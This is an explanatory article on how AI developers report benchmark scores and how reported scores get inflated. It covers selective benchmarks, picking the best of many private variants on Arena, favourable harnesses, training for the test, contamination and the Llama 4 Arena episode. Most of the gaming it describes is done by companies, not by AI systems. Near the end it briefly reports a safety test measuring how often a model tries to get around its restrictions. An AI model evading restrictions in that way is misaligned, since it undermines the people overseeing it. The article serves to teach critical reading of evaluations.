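# Reporting standards for multi-metric AI evaluations and their effect on metric gaming

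## What a multi-metric evaluation report contains

Companies publish tables of test scores with the AI models they release, and most of those scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. A metric is a rule that turns a model's answers into a number, such as the share of questions it got right or its cost in dollars per task. A multi-metric evaluation gives several such numbers for one model. A metric portfolio is the set of benchmarks and metrics that a release or paper reports. A suite is a named collection of them that its makers want everyone to report together.

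Benchmarks have shaped AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links the slump in AI funding after 1987 partly to a speech-to-text test on which the leading AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods. It links the revival of neural networks in 2012 to ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Yet in most announcements the developer picks the tests, runs many of them itself and decides which results to print, and reporting standards are meant to limit that freedom.

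### One line of a release table

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*) and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's launch page for the first model, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains 40 rows of scores. One row, labelled "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)", gives the model 72.6%. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know the model version, the benchmark, the subset, the metric, the harness, the sampling settings, the number of runs and who ran the test. OpenAI supplies most of these details.

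The model version can be hard to identify because one product name can cover several systems. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, the interface that programmers use, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. The difference can be larger with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that send prompts on some sensitive topics to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which those filters blocked some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8, so the score reported for Fable 5 was partly based on Opus 4.8's answers.

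OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. XLANG Lab and collaborators introduced it in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) with 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, email and a bank account. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The date in OpenAI's label identifies a release of the task files, which the benchmark's makers have revised since June. The offline set leaves out tasks that need internet access, and *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that used the same August release, reports that this set has 82 tasks. So 72.6% is an average over 82 tasks, not the 108 that a reader who knew only the benchmark's name would assume.

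"Partial score" is the metric. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the grader gives task *i* a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1 according to how many the model satisfied and how much each one weighs. For *N* tasks:

- partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*
- binary (or strict) score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

Four tasks with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 yield a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 25, because the binary score counts only tasks with a score of 1. XLANG Lab treats the binary score as primary. Its best configuration at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial. OpenAI reported only the partial score. Both scores are averages, so readers need item-level data, a record of the result on each test item, to see which tasks the model failed.

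The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a model on a benchmark. Most official OSWorld 2.0 baselines use only the mouse and keyboard, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets its model type commands directly into the machine. Step limits matter too, and XLANG Lab tried limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. OpenAI's launch page doesn't list the tools or the step limit used to get the 72.6%.

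Sampling settings govern how the model generates its answers. They include temperature, which controls randomness, and effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the 72.6% is the best result across several settings, not the result at one setting fixed beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 instead specifies a standard configuration of maximum effort, default temperature and an average over five trials, and notes any exceptions test by test.

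Averaging over trials matters because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 fifteen times per task and still had a standard error of roughly two points. OpenAI does not state how many runs it used for its OSWorld figure. Claude Opus 5 has 70.2% in the same row, and without the number of runs, nobody can judge whether a lead of 2.4 points exceeds the noise.

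A first-party result comes from the model's developer, and a third-party result comes from someone else. OpenAI's 72.6% is first-party. The 70.2% beside it, for Opus 5, is third-party, since the team that built the benchmark produced it for their own leaderboard. Anthropic reports 75.4% for Opus 5 on the same metric, after further corrections to the August tasks and grading scripts. Both Opus 5 figures may be accurate.

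### Why one number is not enough

Suppose two invented models have answered the same 100 questions.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 79% |
| Calibration error | 11 points | 1 point |
| Accuracy on reworded questions | 70% | 77% |
| Cost per question | $2.40 | $0.60 |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Model A gives 95% confidence for every answer and gets 84% right, an error of 11 points. Model B gives 80% and gets 79% right, an error of one point. When confidence varies, testers usually group answers of similar confidence and average the gaps. Robustness is how well performance holds up under changes that should make no difference. Rewording the questions lowers Model A's accuracy by 14 points and Model B's by two, which puts B ahead. Model A gets five more answers right per 100 questions but costs $180 more, or $36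 per extra correct answer. A developer that printed only the accuracy row would make A look like the better model, and A may well be better for a user who checks every answer and cares little about money.

Metrics for real releases diverge in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes comparisons, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol gained two points over its predecessor on that index but lost three on the company's index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models for factual accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%, a measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Both results are possible because plain accuracy does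 not penalize wrong guesses.

Anthropic found something similar in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. It also beat its predecessor on most capability tests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

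### Release tables, system cards, leaderboards and dashboards

A release table is the set of scores in a launch announcement, and the developer chooses its rows. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. OpenAI labels eight of them as internal tests, which outsiders normally cannot repeat, and gives scores for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in only eight of the 40.

A system card is a longer document in which the developer describes a model's training, safety tests and capabilities. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The company ran most of the tests itself and took most figures for rival models from those models' developers or from public leaderboards. When the OSWorld 2.0 task files changed, it retested two older Claude models to keep scores comparable across its own models.

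Leaderboards rank models on one benchmark or a few related ones, and the benchmark's owner usually maintains the list. Mercor, for instance, owns the software-engineering benchmark APEX-SWE and tested Claude Fable 5 on it before launch. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a score of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. Other owners accept scores that developers submit, so a leaderboard run by a third party may include developers' results for their own models.

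A dashboard displays many metrics for many models, and its operator updates it as new models appear. Artificial Analysis shows cost and speed next to its index, listing GPT-6 Astra at $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task. The operator also changes the tests. For version 5 of the index, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three, then published scores for current models on the new set. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on version 5, while OpenAI's launch table gives it 61.2 on version 4.1.1. Because the index kept its name, a reader who missed the version number could mistake the difference for a decline in the model.

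| Type of report | Who chooses the rows | Who runs the tests | Whether old entries get a re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release table | Developer | Mostly the developer; it often copies rivals' scores | Occasionally |
| System card | Developer | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers | Sometimes, for the developer's own models |
| Leaderboard | Benchmark owner | Owner, or developers who submit scores | Depends on the owner |
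| Dashboard | Operator | Mostly the operator | Often, for current models, when the tests change |

Company reports and third-party dashboards can overlap. OpenAI's release table, for example, lists the Artificial Analysis index, a third party's dashboard score, among the company's own results.

### Gaming, improvement and error

Metric gaming means raising a reported score in ways that do not improve the ability readers take the score to measure. It is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters (2025)* defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon its makers intend it to measure. In honest improvement, which is the ordinary case, the ability improves and the score rises with it on both the published items and new items of the same kind.

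Whether a score counts as gamed depends on what readers take it to mean, which can be hard to settle. FrontierCode is a coding benchmark whose graders fail a change that strays outside the task, even a helpful one. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points this way and that an instruction to be brief reduced the stray edits, but it published the scores obtained without that instruction. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with a message that included an instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup. It printed the message in a footnote, saying that the wording resembles the instructions in its coding product, Codex, and that it did not optimise the message for the test. The resulting score seems a fair measure of what Codex users get, but it probably overstates how well the model stays within a task without being told to. Calling this gaming would be a stretch, mainly because OpenAI disclosed the message.

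Unintentional errors can raise or lower a score. The reference prompt for BenchCAD, a test of writing code for three-dimensional parts, contained a typo that swapped all four camera positions in the images shown to models. Anthropic corrected it, and the benchmark's maintainers have adopted the fix. In *RSIAgent*, one of the 82 OSWorld tasks failed during setup and the researchers counted it as zero, which can lower the average by up to 1.2 points.

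Outsiders often cannot tell an error from a choice by looking at the number alone. On an internal test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser, OpenAI reports 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a sevenfold difference. A footnote explains that a limit of 300 turns had lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The footnote lets readers correct Astra's advantage to a little over threefold, which they could not otherwise have done.

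Developers can game a metric without being dishonest. Goodhart's law, as quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A benchmark score is informative as long as the main way to raise it is to build a better model. Once sales and prestige depend on the score, developers have reason to look for easier ways to raise it, and each one they find weakens the link between score and ability. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted weight in its index towards test sets that developers cannot see, saying it did so to prevent gaming.

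### Two kinds of standard

Reporting rules, like private test items, are a defence against metric gaming, and they come in two forms. A disclosure standard specifies what a developer must state about any score it publishes. One example is Evaluation Cards, a proposed template for documenting how a score was produced. A suite standard specifies which benchmarks and metrics a developer must report for a domain. The best-known precedent is HELM, a Stanford project that scores many models on a common set of tasks and metrics.

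The OSWorld row illustrates the difference between a disclosure standard and a suite standard. A disclosure standard would have required OpenAI to add the step limit, the tools and the number of runs to its 72.6%, but not the binary score, and OpenAI could have complied by leaving OSWorld out of the table. A suite standard for computer use would have required the binary score next to the partial one, perhaps with cost and safety figures, but OpenAI could still have chosen a generous step limit without disclosing it. Anthropic reported both metrics for Claude Fable 5.1, with scores of 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict. OpenAI correctly labelled its figure as a partial score, so a reader who knows the benchmark can see that the primary metric is missing, but not what it would have been.

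## How developers can raise reported scores without a better model

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for reporting only the partial score on OSWorld 2.0, but omitting results is one of several ways a developer can raise its reported scores without improving its model. A developer can choose which benchmarks to show, test many variants of a model and publish the best result, or run the model with a favourable harness or a larger compute budget. These choices don't change what any model can do. Scores can also rise because of how a model is trained. In benchmark-specific training, a developer trains or tunes a model for a benchmark's task or format. In contamination, test items or their answers end up in the training data, on purpose or by accident.

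An outsider can expose a score that came from a lucky variant or a generous budget by rerunning the released model with a standard harness. Exposing contamination requires new test items, because a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce its score on the old ones.

### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Suppose two models are equally good, and noise alone decides which of them leads on each of 20 benchmarks. Each model will lead on about ten. A developer that prints five of its ten wins has a table with five wins and no losses, and every figure in it is accurate. If the noise is independent and there are no ties, the chance that a given model leads on at least five benchmarks is

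- 1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 99.4%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to lead on none, one, two, three or four. The chance that both models lead on at least five is 98.8%, so the two companies could nearly always publish clean sweeps over each other in the same week. If someone had fixed the five benchmarks beforehand, a given model would have won all five only once in 32 tries.

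To detect omitted benchmarks, a reader needs a list of every benchmark the developer ran, or a list the developer fixed before it saw any results. A table that includes some losses is mildly reassuring, though it can still omit worse ones. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, its own figures put the model behind three rivals on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, with 89.5% against 92.7% to 94.3% (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). The same figures put it ahead on a hard health benchmark.

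Developers also have good reasons to drop a benchmark. Every leading model may score near the maximum on it, it may contain known errors, or it may test something the product isn't for. But a developer can apply these reasons selectively, dropping a flawed benchmark when its model does badly and keeping an equally flawed one when its model does well. The best clue to selective use is probably whether the developer gave its reason before or after running the test.

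### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Near the end of development a company usually has several candidate versions of a model, which differ in training recipe or settings. Suppose ten of them are equally good and their scores scatter around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will, on average, score about 3.1 points above that average. For *n* independent scores with a normal distribution, the expected excess is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends only on *n*:

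| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | Excess when the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Because the variants are equally good, the whole lead is luck, and the winner would on average score at the common level on a fresh test. In practice, variants differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true ability varies between variants with standard deviation *τ* and noise has standard deviation *σ*, the real share of the lead is on average *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²). With both at 2 points, the best of ten scores about 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is real.

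Testing several variants of a model and picking the one that scores best is hard to condemn outright, because a company has to release one of them and choosing the best is ordinary engineering. The score becomes misleading when the company uses the same test run both to pick the winner and to advertise it. Readers would need to know how many variants the company tested and what each scored, or see the winner tested again on data that played no part in the choice.

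### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most detailed evidence of variant testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The operators, known as LMArena in 2025, turn these battles into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and puts the probability that *i* beats *j* at *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). On the leaderboard's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 17 to about 52%.

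Developers did not have to publish the scores of private variants they tested on the site, so a company could test many and release the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million battles that covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary ones. To count private variants, they collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google, but found none from academic labs. Including the site's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

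The researchers estimated the benefit with a simulation and a real test. The simulation used variants with an average rating of 1200, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20. In the real test, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies finished at 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model finished at 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

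Private testing also gave companies more data, because a developer whose model runs through its own interface sees every prompt users send it. By the researchers' estimate, Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The operators had also retired 205 of the 243 models by cutting their share of battles to almost nothing, but had officially listed 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through while the mix of tasks was changing altered the order of the ranking.

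LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. They put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the 8.8% they attributed to the study. The gap is mostly a matter of definition, since the study's low figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. The reply on access is a better defence against the charge of favouritism than of the scores, because every score would be too high if every developer could publish the best of 27 variants.

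The more important dispute is over the size of the effect. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread of their simulated variants arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism because the gain is proportional to the spread. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 5 points by the table above. It also pointed out, correctly, that the two copies of the Cohere model had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise. But a developer who picks the best of many variants is exploiting that noise. The intervals were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would have gained a little over 20 points. That is far below 100 points, but more than the gap between the two copies,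 which had four other models ranked between them.

LMArena also argued, correctly, that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If 3,000 votes from before the release count alongside 3,000 new ones, half of the excess due to luck remains. With 27,000 new votes, a tenth remains. But companies quote the rating on launch day, when there are few or no new votes.

### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the operators have clearly adopted one. The right-hand column gives the rules from the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

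| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every submitted score, with no retraction | Private variants' scores go only to the developer, which may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; capacity is the only limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
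| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for some new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list of all models retired from battles |

Arena did add protections of its own. It now labels a rating "preliminary" if the votes date from before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes come in. In 2025 the operators had planned such a label only for developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. To get a score on the leaderboard before release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Since July 2025 the operators have also kept a public log of changes in method, the *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its October 2026 entries include one on a new way of scoring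 how reliably models use the command line.

The April policy also let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, for tests of a public model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that appears to be newer, omits this permission. Under both versions, developers can test unlimited private variants, and Arena shares conversation data from private tests with them to help improve their models. Fresh votes correct for luck, so the 2026 rules address the statistical half of the complaint reasonably well. They don't address the advantage of having more attempts and more data, and readers still can't find out how many variants a developer tested to get a rating.

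### Choosing a favourable harness or compute budget

A harness can change a score by more than the usual gap between rival models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites a gain of 10.7 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo from SWE-agent, a coding harness, with the same underlying model. A larger compute budget can raise scores even more. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, five independent attempts and a checker that recognises a correct answer raise its success rate to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

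The scoring script is also part of the harness, and small changes to its rules can affect scores. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the change raised Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on Artificial Analysis's index, but the larger Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50. Nobody was gaming the index in that case, but a developer that tries several scripts and keeps the most lenient one could gain the same seven points.

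The usual suspicion is that developers tune the harness for their own model and not for its competitors. Marie, who compared the tables that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published around the start of September 2026, points out that a new model may get a fresh run, the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, while the scores copied for its rivals may be older or come from lower settings. But a large discrepancy doesn't prove that a developer favored its own model. On AutomationBench, a benchmark for AI agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta's table listed the same model at 50.3%, so the gap can't be explained by Meta handicapping a competitor.

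It can be hard to decide whether a change to the test set-up counts as gaming. OpenAI reported a score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Alejandro Cuadron got a much lower score when he ran the benchmark himself. Reiter (2025) concluded in a blog post that OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless, and he called this gaming. If customers get the model with the same tools and budget, the higher score describes what they are buying, but it is misleading next to the score of a model that ran with less. To tell which case applies, a reader needs the full harness, the limits on time and attempts, the settings for every model in the table, and ideally a second set of scores from a shared harness.

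### Benchmark-specific training

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another AI model judging their answers against those of a Llama model. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data brought no general improvement.

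The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting. LMArena replied that the result has no bearing on the live leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. That goes too far, since rankings on ArenaHard track those on the Arena very closely. But the experiment has a gap, because MMLU measures knowledge, and training on conversations could make a model better at conversation without teaching it any facts. Prompts from users of a different chat service would have made a better comparison. Testing whether the gains carried over to those prompts would have shown whether the training taught the model something generally useful or only something specific to the Arena.

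The practice as a whole is ambiguous in the same way. According to The Decoder, the Arena's operators think it is good if pre-release tests help developers adapt their models to the preferences of millions of people. That view is reasonable when voters prefer answers for qualities that matter in use, but less persuasive if they reward length and cheerful formatting. The ambiguity also arises in coding, where *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench. But those tasks are bugs from real projects, and practice on similar bugs is also how one would train a good programming assistant.

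A detailed account of a model's training data and tuning aims would help readers judge whether it was trained for the test, but few developers give one. Without it, the most informative evidence is the model's score on a second benchmark that measures the same skill in a different format, preferably one released after the model. A large gain on the old benchmark and none on the new one suggests training for the test.

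### Contamination

If contamination has put a fraction *c* of the test items in the training data, and the model answers those items with accuracy *m* and unseen items with accuracy *a*, its reported score is *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model that gets 60% on unseen items and has memorised a tenth of the test perfectly would score 64%, and four points can be enough to change the order of a release table.

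Contamination can happen without intent, because benchmark questions circulate on the web and developers train on web text. It can happen even on the Arena, where users write new prompts every day. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% with near-duplicates included. A company that trains on what its users ask, as many do to improve their products, will therefore train on some future test items without aiming to. That is hard to call gaming, but it can still inflate the company's score.

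A developer's access to a test raises suspicion of contamination even when nobody has shown any. In December 2024, OpenAI promoted its o3 model partly by citing the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, that the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until the launch, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Readers therefore had to take the score on trust without knowing they were doing so, although none of this is evidence that OpenAI did train on the problems.

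To rule out contamination, a reader needs either a search of the training data for the test items, which usually only the developer can do, or the model's accuracy on new items of the same kind and difficulty. Item-level data also helps because it lets a tester compare results on items published before and after the model's training.

### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which placed Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes the developer Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking and regretted not reading the small print. He called the score worthless to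 him because he could not use the model that received it.

LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to tighten its policy, though Meta had broken no explicit rule, according to The Verge. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the site adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. The standard version, which LMArena tested separately, ranked 32nd on 12 April. The two versions were plainly different products, although The Decoder cautioned that the rating gaps between models were often tiny, so the fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality.

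Some people also accused Meta of training on test sets, which would be contamination. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied it and said users saw uneven quality because the services hosting the models had implemented them hastily. The Verge treated the accusation as a rumour.

The case came up again in January 2026, when the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit", and according to the interview, the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The second statement is the reporter's paraphrase in the passage as Branford and Kraft reproduce it, but many later accounts present it as LeCun's own wording. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, for example, puts both statements in quotation marks. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg,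 Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

LeCun's seniority makes his remark more credible, but he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Kahn writes that Meta itself later admitted to using unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks, but does not say where Meta admitted this. Meta's own announcement documents the substitution only for the Arena benchmark. For the other benchmarks, the public evidence is LeCun's remark and press accounts, and nobody has published a list of which version of Llama 4 produced which score.

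## Why different releases and datasets are scored with different metrics

Even when a developer runs one unaltered model on every benchmark, readers can compare it directly with a rival only on the tests that both companies report. The launch tables of autumn 2026 shared few tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 14 benchmarks, Google DeepMind lists 17 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI has 40 rows for GPT-6 Astra. Only two benchmarks appear in the same version in all three tables: AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which covers scientific research. All three companies also tested computer use with OSWorld, but OpenAI used version 2.0 and the other two used version 2.1.

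Some of this variety is necessary, some is accidental, and some probably serves the developer. Requiring everyone to report the same metrics for every dataset would remove the useful differences along with the harmful ones.

### How little release announcements overlap

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, measured the overlap across a year of releases. They read the main announcement for each of the 139 generative models released in 2025 by 11 leading developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China. They recorded every benchmark they found in the announcements, 231 in all, and published the list as the dataset Benchmarking-Cultures-25. For 27 of the models, they found no benchmark in the announcement.

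Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The last three percentages match whole numbers out of 94 releases, not 139, presumably because the researchers counted different sizes of one model as a single release and left out announcements without benchmarks. If developers picked benchmarks independently for each release, two releases chosen at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the fifteenth most common benchmark less than 3% of the time.

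The dataset covers one year, so it can't show whether the overlap is growing or shrinking. Baack and colleagues also included only announcements and excluded system cards (or model cards), so two developers may have published the same score in their cards but advertised different ones. For example, the dataset contains no safety benchmarks because developers usually report those results only in the cards.

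About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and others had little time to adopt a test published in November, which makes the field look more fragmented than it is. The researchers also merged variants of a metric, which has the opposite effect. They counted "HumanEval" and "HumanEval pass@1" as the same benchmark, although only the second specifies that the model gets one attempt at each coding problem. Two releases that share a benchmark in this dataset may therefore still have used different metrics.

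### Answer formats and rare events

Datasets require different kinds of answer, and a metric that suits one kind can be useless for another. Google DeepMind's table mixes percentages with a bank balance in dollars for Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business. The table also reports a metric called F1 for GraphWalks, in which the model must list the points in a network that lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. An answer can contain some of the right points, miss others and add wrong ones, and F1 gives partial credit for such answers. When OpenAI tested models on transcribing sheet music for string quartets, it used a metric that falls as the number of corrections needed rises, since a metric that counted only perfect transcriptions would probably give most models zero.

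Class balance matters as much as answer format. A dataset is balanced if each class of answer makes up a similar share of the items. Datasets for many practical tasks are far from balanced because the event of interest is rare. In code review, for example, programmers check each other's changes before adding them to a project, and accept most of them. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a dataset of 35,640 code changes, of which reviewers rejected 769, or 2.2%.

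The following table shows the results of an invented model that predicts which of these changes the reviewers rejected. A table that compares predictions with the truth is called a confusion matrix.

| | Reviewers rejected the change | Reviewers accepted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the change | 500 | 1,000 |
| Model passes the change | 269 | 33,871 |

Four common metrics come from this matrix:

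- accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right: (500 + 33,871) / 35,640 = 96.4%
- precision, the share of flagged changes that reviewers did reject: 500 / 1,500 = 33.3%
- recall, the share of rejected changes that the model flagged: 500 / 769 = 65.0%
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.333 × 0.650 / (0.333 + 0.650) = 44.1%

A program that passes every change without looking at it is wrong only on the 769 rejected changes, so its accuracy is 97.8%, higher than that of the model that found 500 of them. On a balanced set of 500 rejected and 500 accepted changes, the model has the higher accuracy. If it flags each class at the same rates as before, it flags 325 of the rejected changes and 14 of the accepted ones, for an accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 50% for the program that passes everything.

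| Metric | Model, real mix | Pass everything, real mix | Model, balanced set | Pass everything, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 97.8% | 81.1% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 33.3% | undefined | 95.9% | undefined |
| Recall | 65.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |
| F1 | 44.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |

The useful model's accuracy is 31 points higher than the useless program's on the balanced set but lower on the real mix, a result known as the accuracy paradox. A standard that required accuracy everywhere would therefore produce misleading rankings on rare-event datasets. Requiring F1 everywhere would not make scores comparable between datasets, since the same model with the same behavior gets 44.1% on one mix and 77.5% on the other.

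Safety tests of AI models often concern rare events too. On an internal test of whether a model tries to get around restrictions, OpenAI reports a rate of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.00% for GPT-6 Astra. As accuracy scores, these would be 99.71% and 100%, and most readers would miss the difference. OpenAI sensibly printed the failure rate, marked "lower is better".

### Worn-out tests and different products

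Developers also change their benchmarks when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them, which is called saturation. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated three benchmarks: FrontierMath Tier 4, the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Muse Spark trailed its rivals in April, the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between the best and worst of the six is about seven questions.

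Developers can quickly replace a whole generation of tests when scores saturate. GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers in 2025, according to Baack and colleagues, who measured popularity as the square root of the number of developers times the number of releases. By autumn 2026, only OpenAI's launch table, of the three above, still included it. The three tables contain only two of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A developer that had kept the 2025 list to allow comparison would now be publishing mostly near-perfect scores.

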